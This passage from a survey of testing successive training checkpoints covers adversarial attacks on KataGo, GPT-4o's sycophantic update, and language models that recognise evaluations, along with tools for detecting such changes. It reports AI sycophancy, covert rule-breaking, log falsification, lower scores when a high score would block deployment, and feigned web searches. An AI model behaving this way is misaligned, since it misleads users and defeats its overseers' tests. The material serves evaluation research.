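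The middle column measures less than it seems to, because once positions from an attack are in the training data, the probe tests whether KataGo can resist that attack and no longer tests whether it can judge rings. To a human, the variants are practically the same problem with the same solution, but the network seems to have learned them one at a time.

A better fixed probe would include ring shapes that the developers kept out of training. Wang and colleagues built positions that could serve as a starting point. In one pair, swapping the colors of a few stones completes or breaks a ring without changing the score, the best next moves or which groups are alive. Many KataGo checkpoints still evaluate the two boards very differently. The pair resembles the behavioral tests in Hex, and anyone can run it on every saved network without training anything.

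The researchers also compared the activations of nine successive checkpoints on a ring position from a real game. The two checkpoints trained on the added positions differed sharply from the others from about layer 21 onward. The repair had therefore changed how the network processed rings, but later opponents showed that it did not work for all rings.

Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. They trained an opponent from an early checkpoint of the original, to encourage it to explore, and it induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented it. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

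Researchers replayed the gift opponent against other networks of the same design. The results could mean that only recent networks had the weakness, or that the opponent was highly specialized in exploiting the network it was trained against. KataGo's developer then tested older networks on positions from the opponent's games, and they misjudged those positions too, so the weakness was probably older than the replayed games suggested. Replays can miss a weakness because the opponent must first steer the game into the critical position, and a checkpoint that plays slightly differently may never reach it.

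### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's developers had used too few examples by alternating attack and defense for nine rounds, starting from the June 2022 network. In each round, KataGo trained on a mixture of self-play games and games against the latest opponent, with the latter making up 18% of the total. The opponent then trained against the improved KataGo.

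Every opponent played every version of KataGo, which gives a probe-by-checkpoint table with opponents as rows. When it searched at least 16 positions per move, each new KataGo usually beat the opponent it had trained against and all earlier ones. The next opponent then usually beat it. All nine opponents used rings, and the ninth won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 positions per move and 42% at 65,536.

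Unlike the others, the fifth, sixth and eighth opponents had low win rates against the versions they were meant to beat. If the researchers had stopped after round eight, they might have concluded that KataGo was safe. But the ninth opponent, which trained for longer, beat all the earlier versions too, so the weak opponents had probably got stuck in training. Failing to train a winning opponent is therefore poor evidence that a program has no weakness.

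Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate opponent that had not played the intermediate versions. With less than 5% of the compute used for the final KataGo network, it won 81% of games against that network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% at 4,096 positions, so the nine rounds did make attacks harder. They also weakened KataGo, since the final version lost 66% of its games to the June 2022 network it came from, a deficit of about 115 Elo points.

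### What a trained opponent costs and what it can find

The original ring opponent took about 2,223 days to train on a V100 processor, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Training a similar opponent for each of 20 checkpoints would take almost three times as much compute as training KataGo. Replaying a finished opponent takes far less compute. At fifty games per checkpoint, it would play 1,000 games, about a thousandth of the number it played in training.

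Finding some weaknesses takes far less than 20 days of computing. Wang and colleagues found that checkpoint 127 without search lost every game to a player that chose legal moves at random, because it passed too early, the same weakness their first opponent had exploited. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent, and contrasts it with the computationally intensive tree search behind the KataGo attacks.

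Training also tends to settle on the first strategy that wins. The researchers found the ring only because they blocked the passing trick and started again. The search also produces a player without explaining how it wins, so someone who understood Go had to study the games to recognize the ring. Early in the ring opponent's training, when it was already beating weak checkpoints, the expert could find no consistent strategy.

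Most changes in an agent's strategy are not weaknesses, and an opponent trained to win is not trained to reveal them. For example, a new seeker might lose nearly every game whether it was trained against the hide-and-seek hiders who walled the seekers into a corner or against hiders who had built a fort. Its win rate would then not distinguish the two strategies.

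## Language models: behavior tests on successive checkpoints

Chatbots have no measure of progress as undisputed as a Go program's wins, because there is no final result to show whether a reply was good. The companies that build them judge each new version by a mixture of fixed tests, user ratings and impressions, which can miss a change in behavior, as the tests of game-playing agents did.

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model first imitates ideal responses from people or existing models, then goes through reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score its responses on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In the first year after OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT, it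 released five major updates, each with new post-training. These versions are not checkpoints of one continuous run, but OpenAI likewise has to find out how each new version differs from the last.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Its responses favored pleasing users over honesty, flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time.

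The update had passed through the company's usual checks.

| Check before release | What it covered | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed datasets | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, and high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
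| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | – | Not part of the process |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward signal based on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on this test whether or not its answers had improved.

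OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. These changes included the new signal, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. If OpenAI is right, testing the changes one at a time could not have revealed the problem. But the company gave this explanation within days of the rollback and presented it as a belief rather than an experimental result.

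Unlike box surfing in hide-and-seek, which the designers did not know was possible, sycophancy in GPT-4o was a risk that people at OpenAI had discussed for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process. A simple test, in which a user states a false belief or proposes a bad plan and the tester counts how often each version agrees, would probably have caught the flattery. It might not have caught a model that reinforces someone's despair over a long conversation, and OpenAI says it had paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

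Of the checks, only the expert testers noticed the change, much as people watching games recognized the phases of hide-and-seek. But their warning was vague. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call," which is easier to say in hindsight. To decide how much weight to give such impressions, the company would also need to know how often testers feel uneasy about versions that turn out to be fine.

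OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and to publish known limitations with each update. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction in training.

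OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access. In both cases, the new tests came only after the behavior had appeared in use.

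### When a later checkpoint recognizes the test

Adding a test helps only if it measures the same thing at every checkpoint. Evaluation awareness, a language model's recognition that it is being tested, can prevent this.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, worked with OpenAI to study covert behavior, such as lying to users or secretly breaking rules. The resulting paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), compares an early and a late checkpoint of an experimental reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The share of responses in which the model's written reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

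The study also showed that this recognition affects behavior. In experiments with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, reasoning about being evaluated reduced the rate of covert actions. If a is the share of responses in which a model recognizes the test, the rate that the researchers measure is

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not recognize the test and in 1% when it does. If it recognizes 2% of test cases, the measured misbehavior rate is 9.8%. The rate is 8.1% if it recognizes 20.6% of them and 2.8% if it recognizes 80%. If recognition rose from 2% to 80% across checkpoints, the rate in the probe-by-checkpoint table would fall by more than two thirds, although the model's behavior outside tests had not changed.

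Researchers can't solve this by discarding the responses that mention a test. The remaining responses are a different sample, drawn disproportionately from the less suspicious scenarios, and a model may recognize a test without saying so.

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, a closer look at the run, which was part of o3's training. On capability tests, such as hard engineering tasks, the model never mentioned alignment tests during the run, so it had not simply become more inclined to talk about tests everywhere. But reasoning about the broader question of how a scenario is graded or monitored increased on both capability and alignment tests. Longer reasoning does not fully explain this increase, which also occurred where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

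The effect on behavior was less regular than the formula suggests. One test measures whether the model changes its private survey answers when it then has to give a copy to a safety board. The rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during the run and ended near where it began, while reasoning about oversight increased. This lack of net change could mean that recognition made no difference, or that it offset some other change.

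Schoen and Nitishinskaya used a paired design similar to the paired tasks for AdA. In one version of a quiz, the model is told that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, and in the other, that scoring below the same threshold will. Evaluation awareness rose substantially during training only in the first version, so the rise depended on the incentive and not just on the quiz format.

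The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice that, as training went on, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to mean graders outside the scenario. A program that searched for a fixed list of words would therefore have measured different things at different checkpoints.

For two tests, the post gives rates for both the late checkpoint and the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training, including safety training.

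| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight, late checkpoint → released model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → released model |
|---|---|---|
| Log falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The average rate of misaligned actions over the two tests falls from about 48% to 6%, which hides the increase on the quiz. The improvement in the first row is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. OpenAI says it is working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

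### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for a 2025 model, compares an early snapshot from post-training with the final model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They trained it on a single snapshot and checked that it worked about equally well on others, so they could follow the same features through training.

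Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most on tests of misaligned behavior. On ordinary documents, the features hardly changed, and on generic chat questions the largest changes mostly concerned conversation format. One group of tests used "honeypots," invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. For these, the researchers measured activations only on the scenario text, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase.

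They then shifted the activations away from these features and related ones. Without this intervention, the final model mentioned that it was being tested over 80% of the time on 100 honeypot prompts and never misbehaved. With some features suppressed, it misbehaved in up to 8–9% of cases. Suppressing ten random features never led to misbehavior, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the increase. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time without intervention. Suppression increased misbehavior more in an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 than in the final model, in some cases to above Sonnet 4's rate.

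Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness caused only part of the improvement during training. How much it contributed depends on the test. On scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned being tested only 10% of the time, and suppressing this awareness produced no misbehavior. The experiments have weaknesses. The researchers adjusted the strength of the shift by hand, and a strong shift can damage the model's reasoning. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so the original score of zero may partly reflect practice.

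The method could make a probe-by-checkpoint table easier to interpret. Each test would have two rows, one for the model as it is and one for the model with its recognition of the test suppressed. If only the first row improved across checkpoints, the model would probably be getting better at recognizing the test. Researchers would have to use the same strength of shift at every checkpoint, and outside testers could not use the method without access to the activations.

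### Describing differences without a list

These methods all start from scenarios that someone chose because of a particular concern. Another approach collects ordinary responses from two versions of a model and has a program describe how they differ. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents such a procedure, with a limit on false findings.

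The researchers sort a large collection of prompts into groups by topic and have both models answer them. For each group, a language model reads 20 pairs of answers and writes a short description of the difference. A second language model then tests the description on answers to other prompts from the same group. It reads one answer at a time, without being told which model wrote it, and uses the description to rate from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the first model. The researchers score each description by how well these ratings separate the two models' answers, on the same scale as the Capture the Flag probes, where guessing gives 50%. They set the passing threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the descriptions that pass should be false.

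In a first check, one copy of a model received hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personalities, with four runs for each. The procedure recovered the personality in every run. This was a fairly easy test, because the instructions affected almost every answer and a run counted as a success if even one group of prompts led to a matching description. On average, 65% of the groups led to a match.

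They then compared models before and after three real changes. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Statements about personality (135 groups) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50 groups) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edits to individual facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
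| Removal of knowledge about Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

The second row contains the most surprising result. The ten edits should have changed only the facts they targeted, one of which concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. But the edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. A standard test that asks the model to answer "yes" or "no" to the personality statements showed almost no change. A probe suite written beforehand would be very unlikely to include Albanian politics.

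The zero in the last row is the best indication of how the procedure behaves when there is little to find. If two models did not differ at all, the chance of any of the 135 descriptions passing the threshold would be at most 5%. None passed in any of the three runs. Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself would be a stricter check, because every description that passed would be false.

Passing the test shows only that a description helps tell the models apart. A long description can pass because one of its claims is right, and Pope and colleagues warn that its other claims may be wrong. The procedure also misses rare behavior, because something that appears in 1% of one model's answers and never in the other's would raise the score only from 50% to 50.5%.

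Applying this method to a training run would be cheap. Writing and testing a description costs about nine cents, so comparing each of 20 checkpoints with the next, using all 200 groups, would cost about $340 plus the cost of generating the answers. But false alarms would accumulate. If the 19 comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a run where nothing changed would have a 62% chance of at least one, even with only one of the three prompt collections. The threshold would have to account for the whole series. Differences between neighboring checkpoints may also be too small to detect, so it would make sense to compare each checkpoint with an early one too.

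Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two methods on 1,000 prompts from conversations between real users and chatbots. In one, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar notes and summarizes them. The other uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that occur more often in one model's answers. The researchers then checked every description on 500 new prompts and separated two questions that a single score would mix together:

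frequency = share of prompts where the described behavior appears

accuracy = among those prompts, share where the description names the right model

Other researchers had trained one of the models to give risky financial advice. The description of its harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. A description of factual errors in another model had a frequency of 26.5% and an accuracy of 72.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

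Both methods also detected undocumented formatting changes in a commercial model, Google's preview of a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers confirmed the changes by counting. Tables had gone from 0.7% of responses to 13.9%, and mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Both methods failed on a model that had learned to assume that the user is a woman, reporting only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. The researchers later found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its answers to these prompts. This failure was visible only because somebody had planted the behavior. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to count the differences a method misses between two ordinary checkpoints.

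One remedy is to exaggerate the differences before looking for them. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and Anthropic combined the scores of two versions of Claude:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If the new model gives a word a score of 2, the old model gives it 1, and α is 1, the amplified score is 3. Words that the new model favors more than the old one become even more likely, so it should take fewer samples to find a rare new behavior. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention being tested more often. It also made the model blunter, probably because training had reduced sycophancy, and some replies began by offering a "reality check." The amplified model shows the direction of a change, but not how often the behavior occurs in the unamplified model.

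### Audits by another model, and tests from real use

A language model can audit another through open-ended conversations, using scenarios and scoring dimensions that people choose in advance. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's procedure, an investigator model holds 2,300 sessions with each model under study, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigator plays the user, invents the results of the other model's tool calls, and can go back and try a different approach. A third model then scores the behavior on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic has also run an auditing agent on both its own and OpenAI's models, and reported some concern about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3.

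The investigator and the judge may miss the same things as the model they examine. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later Anthropic report, objects that the evaluators come largely from one family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For example, a judge that has learned to flatter might fail to flag flattery as unusual.

Repeated use can also make tests less informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that if developers run the same tests on many snapshots and keep adjusting the training until most of them pass, a passing result is weak evidence that the model is aligned. Similarly, the replayed ring attack on KataGo lost its value as a test once the training data included positions from the attack.

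Developers can get newer tests from real conversations. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to detect failures from users' responses, which would suit a case like GPT-4o but works only after release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* tries to find failures earlier by simulating a candidate model's deployment and auditing its responses for new kinds of misbehavior. Across four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, including one where the researchers made their predictions without knowing the outcome, the method gave informative estimates of how often misbehavior would occur in use. Its estimates of evaluation awareness were also much closer to those in real traffic than estimates from traditional tests were.

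One example suggests that such tests can detect a behavior that nobody had listed. The forum user Jayjader quotes OpenAI describing tests it had built entirely from conversations with GPT-5. When OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.1, it found that the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. A training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. If this secondhand quotation is accurate, prompts from an older model's conversations elicited a behavior that only the newer model showed.

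These tests usually take place shortly before or after a release. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should also test checkpoints from the middle of training, because a tendency may appear during the run and no longer be visible by the end. In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs a fixed set of tests from the evaluator and returns the responses. Apollo Research prefers that evaluators have direct access to the checkpoints, so they can follow up on odd behavior with new tests. For a pilot study, it proposes choosing two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and sharing only the training data used between them.

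## When a fixed suite can register a new strategy

A probe suite can show a new strategy only if three conditions hold. At least one probe must create a situation in which the agent uses the strategy. The recorded metric must change when the agent uses it, and that change must be larger than the differences that chance produces between two checkpoints.

### The strategy has to appear in the test

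Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent to move a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid of cells. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and anywhere in the others, and the agent earned more the sooner it reached the cheese. Its behavior went through distinct phases with rapid transitions. At first it moved up or left at random, then it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

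If a tester always puts the cheese in the corner, the last two phases produce equally short routes and equal scores, so the test does not register that the agent has learned to look for the cheese. One probe with the cheese somewhere else would register it. Similarly, box surfing in hide-and-seek cannot appear in an arena without ramps.

Even in the right situation, a rare strategy may be absent from the sample. If an agent uses it in a share p of episodes, then

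chance of seeing it at least once in n episodes = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A strategy used in 2% of episodes has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 episodes and a 95% chance in 150. If a strategy never appears in 100 episodes, its rate could still be as high as about 3%, since a strategy with that rate is absent from all 100 episodes about 5% of the time.

This bound applies to one checkpoint in the tested situations, not to what another training run would learn. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) separately gives an interval for the probability that a new training run reaches a certain stage. If none of 50 runs reaches it, the 95% interval still extends to 7.1%. With three runs, a strategy that 63% of runs learn would be missing from all three about 5% of the time.

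OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* applies similar reasoning to behaviors that nobody had listed. It assumes that its audit would find any new kind of misbehavior that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. It allows for up to ten new kinds and a total error of 5%, so each kind can have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. A behavior with a rate of 0.00286% meets this requirement, since it should occur about 20 times. If the audit finds nothing new and the assumption holds, new kinds of misbehavior above that rate are therefore unlikely. The only evidence for the assumption is that the audit recovered, in hindsight, one fairly common behavior, the use of a web browser as a calculator.

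### The recorded number has to change

When a new strategy leaves the score unchanged, as the orchard agent's ladder did at first, someone who reads only scores won't detect it, however many episodes they run.

A small effect is almost as bad. Suppose a new strategy adds 30 points whenever the agent uses it, but the agent uses it in only 2% of episodes. The average rises by 0.6 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs

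episodes per checkpoint = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (change)²

If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points from one episode to the next, detecting the strategy from scores alone takes about 27,000 episodes. Watching the games or counting uses of the strategy gives a 95% chance of seeing it within 150 episodes, but counting works only for strategies that someone has listed.

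A more general option is to compare everything the system produces. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) does this by measuring statistical distances between distributions of text, without testing for any particular behavior. One simple distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a model solves a problem by method A 90% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and a later checkpoint reverses these shares, accuracy may stay at 100% while the distance is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. However, the distance doesn't show what changed, and it responds to trivial changes in wording. It can also mislead when a later language model recognizes the test and behaves differently only during it.

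Measures of a network's internals can change when its strategy does not. Elliott and colleagues tracked an estimate of how complex the agent's solution was. The estimate rose sharply at the transitions between phases, as their theory predicted, but it drifted downward during the last phase in every run, while the agent's play and score hardly changed.

### The change has to exceed the noise

Suppose an agent passes a probe in 40% of episodes at one checkpoint and 50% at the next. With 100 episodes at each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a gain of 10 could easily be due to chance. Detecting a real gain of this size 80% of the time takes about 385 episodes per checkpoint.

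Testing both checkpoints on the same levels helps if some levels are harder than others. If the two scores on a level have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their difference is a fifth of what it would be if the checkpoints were tested on different levels, so a fifth as many episodes are enough. In a small enough game, researchers can avoid sampling. The cheese game has only 14,520 states, so Elliott and colleagues calculated each checkpoint's expected score exactly.

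Playing more episodes doesn't remove all the noise, because each training step shifts the parameters a little and behavior can fluctuate with them. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* measured the last 20 of 501 checkpoints. For agents trained with a standard deep-learning method, the typical standard deviation of one run's score over these checkpoints was between 5.1 and 21.0 points, depending on the version and the task. For the study's own method, it was at most 0.6. Some of this variation may come from chance in the test episodes. If a score normally fluctuates by 5 points, a jump of 10 between two checkpoints is unremarkable.

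Deployed language models have a similar problem. OpenAI's researchers found that the rates of many kinds of misbehavior varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may account for some of this variation.

A claim about how agents generally develop, rather than about two particular checkpoints, requires several training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, calls a result from one run "an anecdote." Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that 3 to 10 runs were common. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games and showed that small subsets of these runs could reverse the published ranking of the algorithms.

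Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval instead of a single score. To compute it, a program repeatedly draws runs at random from the existing ones, separately for each game and allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score each time. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. They checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm and found the intervals reliable with about 10 or more runs per game, but too narrow with 3.

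Later work is less optimistic about using few runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that resampling fails when there are too few. In one of its examples, resampling needed 30 runs to distinguish two algorithms, while an interval that assumes less about the distribution of scores needed as many as 1,000. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning benchmarks, concludes that intervals are trustworthy only with at least 100 runs for each algorithm-environment pair.

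For a probe suite, the stricter figure is probably the better guide. Agarwal and colleagues need only 10 runs because they pool the scores from 26 games, 260 in all, into one result. They say that resampling is less useful for a single task with few runs, and each row of a probe-by-checkpoint table is a single task. Their preferred summary, the interquartile mean, also discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, which protects a comparison of algorithms from a few extreme games. But if one probe out of 42 jumps from the lowest quarter to the highest, the summary hardly changes, even though the jump may reflect a new strategy.

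### Five hundred comparisons

XLand's 13 saved checkpoints form 12 neighboring pairs, so comparing each pair on all 42 hand-authored tasks would take 504 tests. At the 5% level, about 25 of them would flag a change even if nothing changed during training.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each comparison must be significant at about the 0.01% level. A difference must then be at least 3.89 standard errors instead of 1.96. The table shows the effect on a probe whose pass rate rises from 40% to 50%.

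| Threshold for each comparison | False alarms expected if nothing changes | Chance of detecting the rise with 385 episodes | Episodes per checkpoint for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 80% | 385 |
| 0.01% (Bonferroni) | 0.05 | 14% | 1,100 |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged changes. The researcher ranks the comparisons, starting with the difference that would be least likely if nothing had changed. The threshold grows with the rank, so for the twentieth comparison it is 20 × 5% / 504, or about 0.2%. This method is more lenient than Bonferroni when a suite contains many real changes, and about as strict when it contains one.

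It takes less compute to use the 5% level to select candidates and then test those again with new episodes. Of the 25 false alarms, about one would pass a second time. But new episodes can't expose a fluctuation in the parameters, because it will appear again whenever the same checkpoint is tested. To detect one, the researcher has to test other checkpoints from the same stretch of training.

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to look at each row as a whole. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses this approach to find when a model begins to prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. A program tries different places to split the series of checkpoints and measures how far the values on each side lie from their own average. Suppose a probe scores 10, 12, 11, 30, 31 and 29. The squared distances from the average add up to 545.5 without a split and to 4 with a split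 after the third score. The method uses all the checkpoints on both sides of a change, so it can detect a modest but lasting rise that no neighboring pair shows clearly. It is less suited to a strategy that lasts for a single checkpoint, which looks much like an outlier.

### The spacing of checkpoints

If a strategy dominates for a shorter time than the gap between checkpoints, the chance that any checkpoint catches it is

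length of the phase / gap between checkpoints

XLand's checkpoints are 10 billion steps apart, so a phase lasting 2 billion steps has a 20% chance of containing one. Doubling the gap lowers that chance to 10%. Having fewer checkpoints also reduces the number of comparisons, but this helps very little. Going from 13 checkpoints to 7 halves the comparisons to 252 and lowers the Bonferroni threshold only from 3.89 standard errors to 3.72. Running the saved episodes at the remaining checkpoints helps more. Doubling the episodes per checkpoint reduces the standard error by 29%, which makes lasting changes easier to detect, though the wider gaps make brief ones easier to miss.

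Researchers can save many checkpoints and test only some of them at first. When two tested checkpoints give different results, researchers can test the one halfway between them, then keep halving the interval that contains the change. Seven such tests narrow a gap of 10 billion steps to less than 100 million. This method can miss a strategy that appeared and disappeared within the gap, because the checkpoints at both ends may look the same.

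Spacing also affects whether a change counts as abrupt. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of language models, defines a breakthrough as the point t where the curve f bends upward most sharply over a chosen distance Δ, that is, where this expression is largest:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

When there is no checkpoint at the required step, the researchers estimate the value there from the surrounding checkpoints. If they average the values at 45,000 and 55,000 steps to estimate the value at 50,000, the expression is zero at 50,000 regardless of what the model did there. Also, because every curve has a sharpest bend, the formula identifies a point even when learning is smooth.

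*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that if a little more training can produce a new capability, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model.

### Estimating rare behavior from small samples

For language models, researchers have developed ways of estimating the rate of a behavior that is too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. They therefore measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply shows the behavior. They convert it to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

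log(share of queries with at least this score) = a × score + b

Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of queries. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The forecast is then at least 0.56% for one in 10,000 and 2.1% for one in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen nothing, but should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to elicit the behavior about once in 50 attempts.

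Jones and colleagues tested the method on dangerous chemical and biological instructions, forecasting from 100 to 1,000 queries to as many as 90,000. The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method depends heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and it assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones. A tenfold error is acceptable for a warning before release, but it could hide a doubling of the rate between two checkpoints unless both forecasts err in the same direction.

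Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a single query produces a harmful answer by sampling from a version of the model whose activations they have shifted toward harmful answers. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the shifted one. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original and 1 in 10 under the shifted version, 500 samples will contain about 50 such answers, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model.

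The same study shows that checking a single reply can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply. After 10,000 samples per request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Harmless rewording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a probe with one fixed wording may badly misjudge the behavior.

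*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a behavior occurs using only the model's replies, whereas Angell and colleagues need access to its activations. The method generates random prompts, keeps those that come closest to producing the behavior, creates similar prompts from them and repeats. If each of two rounds keeps the top tenth, and 30% of the final prompts produce the behavior, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. The researchers measured excessively long and repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. Because the prompts come from a fixed random procedure, the rates are comparable between models, and could be between checkpoints, but they do not show how often users would encounter the behavior.

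These estimators can fail in ways that resemble a change in the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports estimates that collapse to zero, and a method that overestimates the rarest events most. If an estimate collapsed at one checkpoint and not at the next, the behavior would seem to have emerged between the two. All of these methods also require someone to define the behavior in advance.

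### Revising the suite

Adding probes for a strategy that the suite missed improves coverage, but the new average score can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If an agent averages 65% on the original 42 probes and 10% on eight new ones, its overall average drops to 56% although the agent has not changed.

Changes in scoring have the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that some studies reported the best score an algorithm reached during training and others its score at the end. On the Atari games, this choice made more difference than the choice of algorithm, and an algorithm that seemed inferior scored higher than its rival once they applied the rival's scoring rule to it. OpenAI's researchers recalculated GPT-5's published misbehavior rates because the grading program had changed and the old rates were no longer comparable with those of later models.

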